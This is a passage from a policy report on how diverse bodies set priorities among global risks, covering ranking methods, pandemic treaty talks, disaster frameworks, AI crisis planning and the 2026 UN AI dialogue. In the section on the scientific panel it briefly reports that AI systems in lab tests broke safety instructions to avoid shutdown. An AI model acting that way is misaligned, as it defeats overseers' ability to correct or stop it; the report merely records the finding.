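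The repair assumes that expected deaths are the right thing to measure, and not everyone will accept that. Some people think a government should deal with probable disasters before remote ones, even if that means more expected deaths. Others, following Parfit, would give extinction more weight than the number of deaths alone would justify. People can defend either position in public, whereas a 1-to-7 scale favours the probable disaster without anyone having argued that it should.

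### Separating facts from values

It is worth finding out why the groups disagree before looking for a rule for combining their rankings. Two groups can rank risks in opposite orders because they expect different things to happen, or because they expect the same things but care about them differently.

Suppose governments put the chance of a great-power war at 20 per cent and the chance of an AI disaster at 2 per cent, while youth groups put them at 10 and 20 per cent. If both groups consider the two disasters equally bad, they disagree only about facts. Better evidence on AI could bring their rankings together without either side having to compromise.

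Now suppose both groups accept a 10 per cent chance of a war that kills 100 million people and a 0.1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone. That is 10 million expected deaths from the war and 8 million from AI. A group that counts only people alive today will rank the war slightly higher, while a group that also counts the generations who would never be born will rank AI far higher. Since they already agree on the probabilities, more research on those won't settle the disagreement unless it changes the estimates.

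A body can find out whether groups disagree about facts or values by asking each group for its probabilities and values separately. It can then recalculate each group's ranking using that group's own values and the probabilities pooled from all the groups. If the rankings now agree, the dispute was about facts. Any remaining disagreement is about values, and the groups will have to settle it by bargaining or voting.

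Evidence doesn't always arrive in time, and in 2022 discussion alone did little to settle the forecasters' dispute about extinction. If nobody can resolve a factual disagreement for 50 years, groups have to handle it much like a disagreement about values, with a vote or a compromise, although it makes sense to reopen the question when new evidence appears.

Bargaining can also go on indefinitely if the groups' preferences form a cycle. Say governments and civil society agree to put climate first. Youth groups can then offer governments a deal that puts war first, which both prefer to climate. Civil society can respond by offering youth groups a deal that puts AI first, which both prefer to war. Governments can then offer civil society climate again, which both prefer to AI, and the cycle restarts. The groups could prevent this by agreeing to keep any deal for a fixed period, or by putting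 each risk first for a year in turn.

### Ways round a single ranking

A body may not need one list. It could set thresholds, guarantee every risk a share of the budget, score risks openly on several criteria, or publish each group's ranking without combining them.

People who agree on a threshold commit to act on any risk that crosses it, so they don't have to decide whether that risk matters more than another. Astronomers already use thresholds for asteroids. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a warning when an object more than about 10 metres wide has a greater than 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, a group of space agencies, becomes active at the same probability for objects more than 50 metres wide.

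International bodies assessed the threat from an asteroid called 2024 YR4 without governments having to agree whether asteroids mattered more than pandemics. On 29 January 2025 the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 was 1.3 per cent. The UN notified all its member states, the first time it had done so under these arrangements, according to the Global Challenges Foundation. The estimate soon rose to 1.9 per cent, and IAWN put the asteroid's width at 40 to 90 metres, large enough to cause blast damage. The *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* records that the agencies considered it too early to act and decided to keep watching. By the end of February, further observations had ruled out the danger, and the *Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* web page lists the risk as "retired".

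Asteroids suit this method unusually well because astronomers can calculate the probability of an impact and refine it within weeks, which nobody can do for a nuclear war. A threshold that ignores severity can also miss the worst cases. Read literally, the warning rule wouldn't cover a 0.9 per cent chance of an impact by an asteroid 10 kilometres wide, which could threaten everyone alive, although astronomers would almost certainly announce it anyway. And if too many risks exceed the threshold, as most of the AI risks in the study by Saeri and colleagues would at 10 per cent, the body still has to rank them.

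A fund can also divide its budget directly by guaranteeing each risk a minimum share. With $100 million and three risks, it could guarantee $20 million to each and let the groups distribute the other $40 million in proportion to their votes. If governments had 40 per cent of the votes and backed war, civil society had 35 per cent and backed climate, and youth groups had 25 per cent and backed AI, war would get $36 million, climate $34 million and AI $30 million. Every group could support that budget without conceding that its cause came last. Minimum shares may also be good policy, since money often goes further on neglected risks.

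Minimum shares are best known from public spending. The European Union's fund for recovery after Covid-19 required each country's plan to set aside at least 37 per cent for climate and 20 per cent for digital technology. With only two protected subjects, much of the money was still open to negotiation. A guarantee of 3 per cent for each of the UN's 28 risks would use up 84 per cent of the money. It would also give people a reason to dispute how the list is worded, because persuading the organisers to split a risk in two would double its guaranteed share.

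Multi-criteria analysis keeps a single list but shows how the analysts produced it. They score each risk on several criteria, give each criterion a weight, and add up the weighted scores. The table uses invented scores out of 10 and three sets of weights, each listed in the same order as the criteria.

| | War | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm within ten years | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Harm to later generations | 6 | 7 | 9 |
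| How much action would help | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Total with weights of 60, 20 and 20% | **6.6** | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Total with weights of 40, 20 and 40% | 5.6 | **6.2** | 5.0 |
| Total with weights of 20, 60 and 20% | 5.8 | 6.6 | **7.0** |

All three groups could accept every score in the table and still choose different priorities because they weight the scores differently. Publishing the weights lets them see that they disagree about how much later generations should count, which is more useful to debate than whether war is "more important" than AI. If one risk came first under every set of weights, they could agree on the top priority without settling that disagreement.

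The Netherlands has tried this at national level. Pruyt and Wijnmalen (2010), in *National Risk Assessment in The Netherlands*, describe how the government based its 2007 security strategy on a multi-criteria method for classifying threats. The Dutch analysts called their sets of weights "preference profiles". *The validity of the preference profiles used for evaluating impacts*, by Willis, Potoglou and colleagues, examines whether these profiles were valid and how best to develop representative ones. This is worth checking because weights that officials choose on their own can be inspected but may not match what anyone else values.

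By 2013, more than 100 Dutch or British provinces and counties had regional versions of such assessments, according to *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment* (2013). The latest Dutch edition, ANV's *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (2023), rates threats by consequences and likelihood and is meant to inform the national security strategy. A national government has a cabinet that can settle a dispute about weights, but an international body would first have to agree on who chooses them.

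The UN could build a multi-criteria list from its own data. A rule that combined its four measures might well put war ahead of climate inaction in 2026, because war ranked high on all four. Giving most weight to lack of preparedness would instead move technological risks up the list. Xinhua reports that respondents ranked AI 24th and cybersecurity breakdown 26th out of 28 risks for preparedness. However, the scores must show how far apart the risks are on each measure. If they only show the order, combining the measures can produce the same kind of cycle as combining the rankings of governments and youth groups, described at the start of this section.

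Publishing each group's list separately is the least ambitious option and the easiest to defend. The World Economic Forum does this alongside its overall rankings. In its 2026 edition, every type of respondent saw geoeconomic confrontation and misinformation as key risks over two years, while governments and businesses were particularly concerned about economic downturn. Over ten years, university respondents ranked armed conflict between states tenth, while government respondents ranked the concentration of strategic resources and technologies tenth.

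A risk near the top of every list is a shared priority without any rule for combining the lists. Where the lists differ, readers can see who disagrees with whom, and a negotiator can use that to look for a trade. Separate lists are a good basis for a decision, but somebody still has to make it, and each minister can pick the list that suits them.

### How to test the methods

Organisers could compare these methods by experiment. The closest study so far looked at how people read risk charts. *The Risk Matrix*, from the Winton Centre, a Cambridge University centre on communicating risk, describes asking members of the public which of two risks was worse according to the numbers. They got only 11 of 18 questions right with a chart whose cells grew larger as the risk increased. Because the questions had correct answers, the researchers could tell whether a design helped.

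A test of priority-setting could work in a similar way. Organisers would recruit, say, 80 small panels, each with officials, campaigners and young people, and randomly assign each panel to use a points ranking, thresholds, minimum shares or multi-criteria scoring. Every panel would get the same imaginary budget and the same dozen invented risks. The organisers would know each risk's true probability and harm and how far spending would reduce it, but the panels would see only imperfect evidence. Half the panels would see one of the risks split into three.

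Members would state beforehand how they weighed different harms, such as deaths now against losses to later generations. The best method would be the one whose budgets prevented the most harm by those values, changed least when the organisers split a risk into several, and kept the support of members whose favourite did badly. Thresholds might prevent the most harm when the evidence was good but waste money when it was poor. Minimum shares would probably win the most support but do badly when a risk was split. If one method did best on all three measures, international bodies would have a strong reason to adopt it. If none did, they could at least see what they would give up by choosing each method.

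The experiment couldn't show whether governments would follow the list, because panels spend imaginary money more freely than finance ministers spend real money. Organisers could partly test this by giving each panel a small real fund to donate and checking whether its members still chose the same priorities.

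## Do shared priorities lead to plans and money?

A health ministry can agree that pandemics are the top priority and still do nothing about them. Turning that priority into a plan means naming a responsible body, deciding what will trigger action, setting a budget, testing the arrangements in an exercise and scheduling a review. The table gives invented examples for a plan to contain dangerous new viruses.

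| Part of the plan | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible body | The national health agency leads | Each ministry waits for another to act |
| Trigger | Ten linked cases of an unknown disease | Officials argue about how serious the outbreak is while it spreads |
| Budget | $50 million a year for laboratories | The agency has duties but no staff |
| Exercise | A two-day rehearsal every year | Hospitals discover in a real outbreak that they can't share test results |
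| Review date | A public report every two years | The plan goes out of date and nobody notices |

Triggers are often the hardest part to agree on, because governments must commit before they know what the crisis will be or who will pay for it. That was much of their objection to the Emergency Platform. Review dates are easier to agree on, since a government can promise to review a plan without promising to accept the findings.

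### What respondents think stands in the way

Respondents to the UN's 2024 risk survey did not think that choosing the wrong priorities was the main obstacle to managing risks.

| Obstacle | Times named, across all 28 risks |
|---|---|
| Weak governance or coordination | 1,568 |
| Lack of political consensus | 1,388 |
| Lack of trust and accountability | 1,026 |
| Wrong prioritisation of risks | 871 |
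| Inadequate data and information | 823 |
| Resistance from the public, politicians or companies | 701 |
| Inadequate funding | 640 |

Wrong prioritisation accounts for about 9 per cent of the obstacles that respondents named, and the top two obstacles account for 30 per cent. These shares don't measure how much harm each obstacle does.

A better list of priorities would help more with some risks than others. The United Nations reports that wrong prioritisation was a particular concern for environmental risks, while lack of political consensus was an especially strong barrier for large-scale war and geopolitical tensions. Governments already know that war is dangerous, but they disagree about who is threatening whom.

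Respondents also rated international institutions higher for identifying risks (an average of 4.7 out of 7) than for reducing them or limiting the damage (4.1 each). Listing priorities mostly improves how institutions identify risks, which they already do best.

allAfrica reports that in 2026 respondents named the same three main obstacles, and 86 per cent said that funding for risk reduction was insufficient. Funding had ranked seventh among the obstacles two years earlier, but the questions were different. Almost anyone who works on a risk will say it needs more money, and may still think that poor coordination does more damage. The UN singled out natural hazards and the possible collapse of multilateral institutions as particularly underfunded.

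Respondents in both years thought joint action by governments was the most effective response. In 2024 they favoured it especially for war, geopolitical tensions and weapons of mass destruction. They preferred governments to work with civil society on declining social cohesion, and with companies on supply chains. For the most dangerous political risks, joint action depends on the agreement that respondents thought was hardest to get.

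### Warnings before Covid-19

Pandemics are the best test of whether a recognised danger leads to a plan, because experts had warned about them for years before one happened. In 2011 a committee reviewing the response to swine flu told the World Health Organization (WHO) that the world was ill-prepared for a severe influenza pandemic. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the WHO and the World Bank had set up, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. The first known cases of Covid-19 appeared about three months later.

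Britain had gone further than most countries. It ranked pandemic influenza first on its risk register, made its health department responsible, and in 2016 held a large exercise called Cygnus. The exercise showed that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic, but nobody forced officials to act on the findings, and they had not made many of the recommended changes when Covid-19 arrived.

Plans can also be too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues report that an official British review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and paying more attention to how risks affect one another. Spending the entire budget on the influenza plan would have paid for useful supplies such as protective equipment, but not necessarily for the mass testing that a different virus required.

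### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

Governments began negotiating a treaty after Covid-19 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The WHO describes it as the first legally binding agreement of its kind, but a year and a half later it does not yet bind any country. According to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, countries can't sign it until they have adopted an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits of research on them.

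The annex is meant to set up an exchange in which a country that finds a dangerous new virus quickly shares samples and the virus's genetic sequence, and companies that use them to develop vaccines, tests or drugs give something in return. The Agreement already outlines this exchange. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their output available to the WHO, at least half of it free.

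Developing countries have good reasons to want written guarantees of what they will get in return. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2021 rich countries bought most of the early Covid-19 vaccines. Nearly every regional group that spoke at the start of the September 2026 talks asked for contracts with manufacturers, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026).

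African governments propose that countries or regions keep control of their samples and data. To get access, a manufacturer would need a data agreement with the country or region and a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). These requirements would give countries much more leverage than a promise of help later.

Negotiations could delay vaccine development. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the sequence of the new coronavirus online, and the American company Moderna had designed its vaccine within days. Two sets of negotiations could have added weeks. Companies could avoid most of this delay by signing standard contracts before an outbreak, but the annex would have to give them a reason to sign. Some negotiators also argue that manufacturers can get sequences elsewhere. Pakistan, speaking for its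 region, replied that being able to find data does not amount to having lawful, traceable access to it.

Negotiators had planned to finish in time for the May 2026 World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO members, but agreed on 1 May that they needed longer (WHO, 2026). By November they had held nine rounds of talks without agreement, though Brazil's ambassador, a co-chair, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). They have scheduled more rounds for January, February and March, and now aim to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly.

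Even if they succeed, 60 countries must then ratify the Agreement before it takes effect. The WHO's tobacco treaty needed only 40 ratifications and took effect 21 months after its adoption. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029, more than nine years after Covid-19 appeared.

Several basic questions were still open in September. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) lists the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential, the role of laboratories and sequence databases, and the governance of an advisory group. Ramakrishnan writes for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests, and reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush because the stakes were so high. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, took the opposite view in November, telling negotiators, "You do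 not need to design a perfect system for all time."

Tedros is probably right if governments can correct the annex later. If the chance of a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 is 2 per cent a year, there is about a 4 per cent chance that one will start during two more years of talks, before the system exists. But developing countries' caution is understandable, because they have leverage now, when the whole Agreement depends on their consent, and may never have as much again.

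Both sides already want to prevent the next pandemic, but they disagree about who should give up what. Even if they agreed more firmly that pandemics matter, it would do little to end this dispute.

### Money and attention since Covid-19

After Covid-19, governments created the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts. Since 2022 it has supported laboratories, disease monitoring and health workers in poorer countries. By late 2024 donors had pledged roughly 3 billion dollars in total. The WHO and the World Bank had estimated that poorer countries needed about 10.5 billion dollars more in international funding every year.

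The assembly that made pandemics a legal priority by adopting the Pandemic Agreement also cut the WHO's budget within days of that vote. It approved 4.2 billion dollars for 2026 and 2027, 21 per cent less than officials had first proposed. The United States, once the WHO's largest donor, was leaving the organisation. Aid for health in poorer countries also fell, from about 80 billion dollars in 2021 to about half that in 2025. Some decline was inevitable, because much of the 2021 total paid for the response to COVID-19.

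Attention to biological risks has faded too. In 2024, new pandemics or other biological threats were among the top ten risks in three of the UN survey's seven regions. allAfrica reports that neither was in the top ten in any region in 2026. A September headline in Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), suggests that people close to the talks had noticed the decline in attention.

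That month, national leaders were due to approve a UN declaration on pandemics by consensus. The July draft, the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), acknowledged that the world was "still insufficiently prepared" and looked forward to a "timely conclusion" of the talks on the annex, without giving a date. The United States and a few other countries objected, so the General Assembly voted on 12 October. It passed the declaration by 153 to 3, with 2 abstentions, according to allAfrica's *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus* (2026).

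The vote suggests that governments still treat pandemics as a priority, but the declaration isn't binding, so voting for it didn't commit them to anything. How much a government pays into the Pandemic Fund is better evidence of its priorities.

### The Sendai Framework and ordinary disasters

Governments have done better at reducing deaths from floods, storms and earthquakes. In March 2015, in the Japanese city of Sendai, they adopted a non-binding plan called the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, which runs until 2030. It has seven global targets:

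- fewer deaths
- fewer people affected
- smaller economic losses relative to GDP
- less damage to essential infrastructure and services
- more countries with national and local disaster strategies
- more international support for developing countries
- wider access to early warnings

Most of the targets call for a "substantial" change without giving a percentage, so they aren't much stricter than the promises in the *Pact for the Future*. They differ from the Pact in their follow-up, because governments agreed on 38 indicators for measuring progress and have reported their results through an online system since 2018. Governments assess their own progress, and their reports have gaps. UN DESA's *From Risk to Resilience* notes that only 71 countries break down their data by sex and 31 by disability. A government that doesn't know how many disabled people died in a flood will struggle to design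 a better evacuation for them.

Civil society, youth groups, scientists and others also have a permanent channel, the Stakeholder Engagement Mechanism run by the UN's disaster office. Through it they can comment on policy and take part in the office's global conferences. They have no vote, but many can act on their own. More than 1,800 local governments have joined a UN programme to make cities more resilient, and they can improve drainage or repair warning sirens without waiting for a treaty.

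Countries' reports suggest that the average yearly death rate from disasters fell by about half, from 1.6 per 100,000 people in 2005–2014 to 0.8 in 2014–2023. The number of countries with a national disaster strategy rose from 57 in 2015 to about 130. But the share of people affected by disasters rose by more than two thirds, though better reporting may explain some of the increase.

The lower death rate is not all due to the Framework. The earlier decade included the Haiti earthquake and Cyclone Nargis in Myanmar, which together killed more than 200,000 people by most estimates, so part of the improvement may be luck. Some countries had also made great progress before 2015. In what is now Bangladesh, a cyclone killed about 300,000 people in 1970, while a comparable storm in 2007 killed a few thousand. The death toll fell largely because of warnings, shelters and volunteers.

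The death rate also leaves out Covid-19, although the Framework covers epidemics. Including the roughly 7 million reported Covid-19 deaths would raise the later figure from 0.8 to about 10. The success is therefore limited to disasters that happen often. A government that handles one flood badly will probably face another within a few years, and voters can compare its responses, but nobody can learn to prevent extinction through repeated attempts.

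Disaster risk reduction has also been short of money. Most countries meet only 10 to 25 per cent of their funding needs for it, according to UN DESA. Deaths have fallen despite this shortage, which suggests that some of the best measures, such as warnings and evacuation plans, are fairly cheap. A country can also adopt them alone. Bangladesh could build cyclone shelters without concessions from anyone, whereas the pandemic annex can work only if countries with viruses and countries with vaccine companies both accept it.

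### Preparing functions instead of ranking risks

A group that can't agree on which risk comes first may still agree on what it would need in a crisis. Defence and emergency planners have used capability-based planning for years. They list what a government would have to do in each of a varied set of possible crises, then give priority to the functions that many of those crises require. In 2026 Britain assessed 23 national response capabilities this way.

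Mengesha and colleagues adapted the method to AI in an August 2026 paper. They considered four kinds of crisis: people losing control of an AI system, a dangerous concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each kind they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They aimed for the most varied set of scenarios rather than the most likely ones.

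Each capability combines an action with a target, such as "contain" and "deployed AI systems". Raters first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the capability would meet a need in the scenario, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score how well it would work and how much it might harm others, each on a scale of 1 to 3. Rating all 65 capabilities in all 28 scenarios would take each rater 1,820 assessments, so the pilot covered only 13 capabilities.

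The researchers suggested that a government could start preparing before settling how likely each crisis was or how much risk it would accept, because the same few capabilities did well under most rules for choosing priorities. They recommended naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance and checking that officials have working contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators, neither of which costs much. They judged that governments could not improvise 12 of the 13 capabilities once a crisis had begun, which makes early preparation more urgent.

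A simple example shows why people who rank risks differently might agree. Suppose a secure crisis hotline between governments would reduce the harm from a war, a pandemic or an AI disaster by 30 per cent. Vaccine factories would cost the same and reduce the harm from a pandemic by 80 per cent, but do nothing about the other two. Each board member scores each option by multiplying its percentage for each risk by the weight the member gives that risk, then adding the results.

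| Weight the member gives pandemics | Hotline | Vaccine factories |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | **30** | 16 |
| 50% | 30 | **40** |

The hotline scores 30 for every member, because it works equally well against all three risks and the weights always add up to 100 per cent. If the alternative were a stock of masks that only reduced pandemic harm, by 25 per cent, every member would choose the hotline, however they ranked the risks. Agreement is guaranteed only when one measure does at least as well as the other against every risk. A member who gives pandemics more than 37.5 per cent of the weight will still prefer the factories, so the board would have to return to debating its ranking.

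The pilot had a similar result. General coordination was useful in many crises but rarely enough to end one. When Mengesha and colleagues counted only measures that could change the outcome of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing deployed AI systems.

This is a serious limitation for existential risks, because nobody can respond to extinction after it happens. Preparing for many kinds of crisis can prevent some of them from growing, as when a laboratory detects an outbreak in one town. But preventing a nuclear war or the release of an engineered virus may require limits on particular weapons or experiments. Governments have to consider the danger serious enough to accept those limits, so the disagreement about priorities returns.

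Responses to the worst crises may also need too many things to go right. In some scenarios where people lost control of AI, the researchers judged 12 of the 13 capabilities to be essential. If each worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work at once only about 28 per cent of the time. A government would gain far more safety by making such a crisis less likely.

The method still involves some ranking. If all scenarios count equally, writing more of them about one risk gives that risk more weight. In an earlier American exercise, 12 of the 15 planning scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. The researchers acknowledge this problem and recommend choosing the features of the scenarios openly in advance. They also want governments to revisit the list when agreed warning signs appear. But the method doesn't set a budget or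 specify when to spend it, so planners would still have to find these two of a plan's five parts elsewhere.

### Does money follow rankings or disasters?

People who work on shared rankings usually hope the rankings will attract funding. The UN warns that neglected issues often lose funding, which suggests that they do. If so, health ministries should be worried by the fall in concern about pandemics since 2024, and a better ranking would be worth considerable effort.

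The alternative explanation, which has a good deal of evidence behind it, is that disasters and near misses drive spending, and rankings merely change at the same time. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, US federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from well under $1 billion a year to more than $3 billion in 2002. In December 2014, during the Ebola epidemic, Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funding. The World Economic Forum published its high ranking for infectious disease the following month. Both the funding and the ranking followed the outbreak, so they would have risen together even if neither affected the other.

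Britain's preparations for influenza also fit this account. In March 2005, as bird flu spread in Asia, the government ordered 14.6 million courses of an antiviral drug. It published its first public risk register, with pandemic influenza at the top, three years later.

Spending sometimes rises without a disaster. NASA's spending on finding dangerous asteroids rose from about $4 million in 2009 to about $20 million in 2012, the year before a meteor injured more than a thousand people around the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. Scientists had long argued that the search was underfunded. But President Obama also wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid, so it is hard to know how much of the increase was due to concern about the risk.

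Disasters seem to affect how much governments spend more than rankings do. Rankings may still affect what governments buy, because officials who suddenly receive money are likely to use a plan they already have. Rankings might also slow the cuts after a crisis. Neither effect would be visible in total spending during the year of the crisis.

To settle the question, researchers would need yearly spending on each risk by many governments, from about five years before a ranking to five years after it. They would have to separate preparation from emergency relief, because relief spending after one disaster could otherwise look like investment in preventing the next. They would also need the dates of the rankings and of major disasters. If rankings drive spending, it should increase for risks that rise on the list, even when no disaster has occurred. If disasters drive spending, it should increase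 after a disaster even where the ranking hasn't changed, and a new ranking alone should make little difference.

For the UN's 2024 list, respondents gave the concentration of power through technology and the spread of armed non-state groups the same importance score, but only the first became an official Global Vulnerability. If funding to address the first later grew faster than funding to address the second across many countries, the label might have helped, although the AI boom could also explain the difference. Researchers would need several such pairs from different lists, because a single pair proves little.

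The UN doesn't appear to publish spending figures by risk, and governments rarely organise their budgets that way. A new hospital laboratory might count as pandemic preparation, ordinary health care or both. Researchers could still use the drop in the ranking of pandemics in 2026 to test whether priorities affect spending. They could record governments' spending plans from before the results came out in September, then check their budgets each year until 2031. A major outbreak in the meantime would make the findings much harder to interpret.

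## Can a diverse body speak and negotiate as one?

A body that has agreed on its priorities and a plan still has to persuade governments to accept them, and governments can easily ignore a group whose members contradict one another. To speak as one, the members need wording they can all accept. They also need to agree on who will negotiate for them.

Some diverse groups speak and negotiate as one. The European Union's governments can agree on instructions before treaty talks, and the European Commission then bargains within them. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members and usually speaks through whichever country chairs it that year. But both groups are made up only of governments, which have votes and public money to bargain with.

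The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, is the best recent test of whether governments and other groups can at least speak together. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Dialogue has no power to adopt rules. Its mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and to hold open discussions on how AI can serve development.

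One of the two co-chairs, Estonia's UN ambassador Rein Tammsaar, hoped for more. He said the meeting should spark "AI's San Francisco moment", according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Governments signed the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945 after negotiating it there for two months, but the Geneva meeting lasted two days and they had no treaty to negotiate.

### Who could speak in Geneva

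The meeting was very large, but attendance counts differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Other counts range from 2,200 to 4,200 participants, perhaps because some include people who registered but didn't attend.

Governments and other groups had separate plenary sessions. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave governments two hours on the first day and everyone else one hour. If all 163 delegations had spoken in those two hours, each would have had 44 seconds. Governments and other participants could both speak in the thematic sessions if they signed up in advance. The sessions on AI's opportunities and on unequal access ran at the same time, so a country that sent one official had to miss one of them.

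The subjects came from the General Assembly's resolution. The co-chairs, Tammsaar and El Salvador's ambassador Egriselda López, grouped them into four themes: opportunities, unequal access, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. They also invited written suggestions. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that more than half came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other group. The suggestions were much better balanced geographically than the UN's first risk survey. Still, the themes follow the resolution closely, so the suggestions could probably change only the emphasis.

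### What 40 scientists told the delegates

In the same resolution, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to give governments a common set of facts. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and include two Americans, two Chinese and one Russian. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. The members wrote their preliminary report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and published it five days before the Dialogue.

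They could work that fast partly because they didn't insist on full agreement. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the report as a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". This let 40 people from very different countries speak as one without bargaining over each sentence. But a minister reading the report can't tell whether 25 members accept a particular warning or 39.

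The Panel warned that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods for managing its risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". For example, AI could help people with little training to misuse biotechnology. The Panel also reported that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that AI systems in laboratory tests had broken safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Bengio went further in the press release, saying that science can't currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users" (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)).

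The executive summary gives no probability for any of this and does not mention extinction. Under its mandate, the Panel must also inform policy without recommending any. A delegate could not have learned from the summary whether loss of control mattered more than deepfakes.

Delegates used the report to support what they already wanted. Song Haitao, a Panel member who heads an AI institute in Shanghai, presented its findings on governance. He emphasised that developing countries lack the capacity to assess and audit AI and that China was helping them build that capacity, according to 王 and 陈's Chinese-language article for Xinhua, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (2026). Civil society groups cited the Panel's warning that AI can erode people's shared sense of reality, and asked for a working group on authentic content. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*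 (2026) praised the Panel's findings in general terms and insisted that the Panel stay free of outside pressure.

The Panel's independence soon became a problem. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A government that dislikes a finding can use such ties as an excuse to dismiss it, though they don't show that the finding is wrong. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for developing countries, had argued in June that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

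### Which concerns reached the summary

The Dialogue resulted in a summary that the co-chairs wrote themselves. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas of "emerging convergence" they identified. The table compares these areas with what participants asked for.

| Concern | Who pressed it | Place in the four areas |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI and the capacity to govern it | China, the Group of 77 | Prominent in two |
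| Human rights | EU, Australia, Uruguay, civil society | Part of one |
| Child safety | Guterres, EU | Singled out under human rights |
| Loss of control | The Panel, some civil society groups | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance and lethal force | Civil society | Not mentioned |

The fourth area is the need for governments, companies and others to cooperate, with the UN as a place to do it.

Access had the broadest support. The Chinese ambassador asked for a focus on capacity building and defended each country's right to choose AI products without taking sides, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for money and measurable progress in its statement, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Three legal scholars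 assessing the meeting in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) thought access was the only recurring theme that could produce real commitments, because it fits the UN's existing work on development.

The same scholars doubted that the participants shared much else. They looked for a common understanding of the problem in the delegations' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their approach on human rights law, while the Group of 77, Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights. The scholars concluded that human rights divide countries, yet the co-chairs listed them as an area of convergence.

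The co-chairs may have been right that nobody would object, since silence isn't opposition and Japan has accepted human rights language in many other texts. But a shared priority requires more than a lack of objections, and a government that didn't raise the subject in its own statement is unlikely to spend much on it.

Aneja and Gupta have a different complaint, that the organisers assumed more access to AI is good for everyone and put it ahead of safety and rights. They also found that the use of AI in war and domestic surveillance was largely missing. The UN discusses military AI in separate talks, which explains some of the gap but not the absence of surveillance. Their criticism about access is a little too strong. The Panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI systems, and a country that can't test a system can't do much to make it safer. Capacity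 building can therefore be a safety measure if it pays for people who can test AI as well as people who can use it.

### What civil society and young people obtained

Civil society groups had a large part in the consultations but a much smaller one in the result. At the end of July, five coalitions published a joint account of the meeting, the *Civil Society Read Out Report* (Global Network Initiative, 2026). They wanted the co-chairs to make precaution the starting point for developing AI and to name uses that governments should ban or suspend, including mass biometric surveillance, AI that makes lethal force possible, and AI that significantly increases biological or nuclear threats. Global Partners Digital (2026) had asked for such "red lines" before the meeting. None of the four areas of convergence includes a ban or the word "precaution".

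The coalitions also complained that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little representation and that outsiders had few chances to talk directly with governments. Some of their requests for next time are basic, such as confirming speakers' places and giving them two weeks' notice of panel changes.

Young people seem to have gained less. According to eTrade for all, panellists said that children and young people must have a meaningful voice in decisions about AI. But the four areas mention children only as people to protect, and don't mention youth groups. The five coalitions asked for special attention to youth organisations at the next meeting, which suggests they weren't satisfied with this one.

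### The summer's other AI meetings

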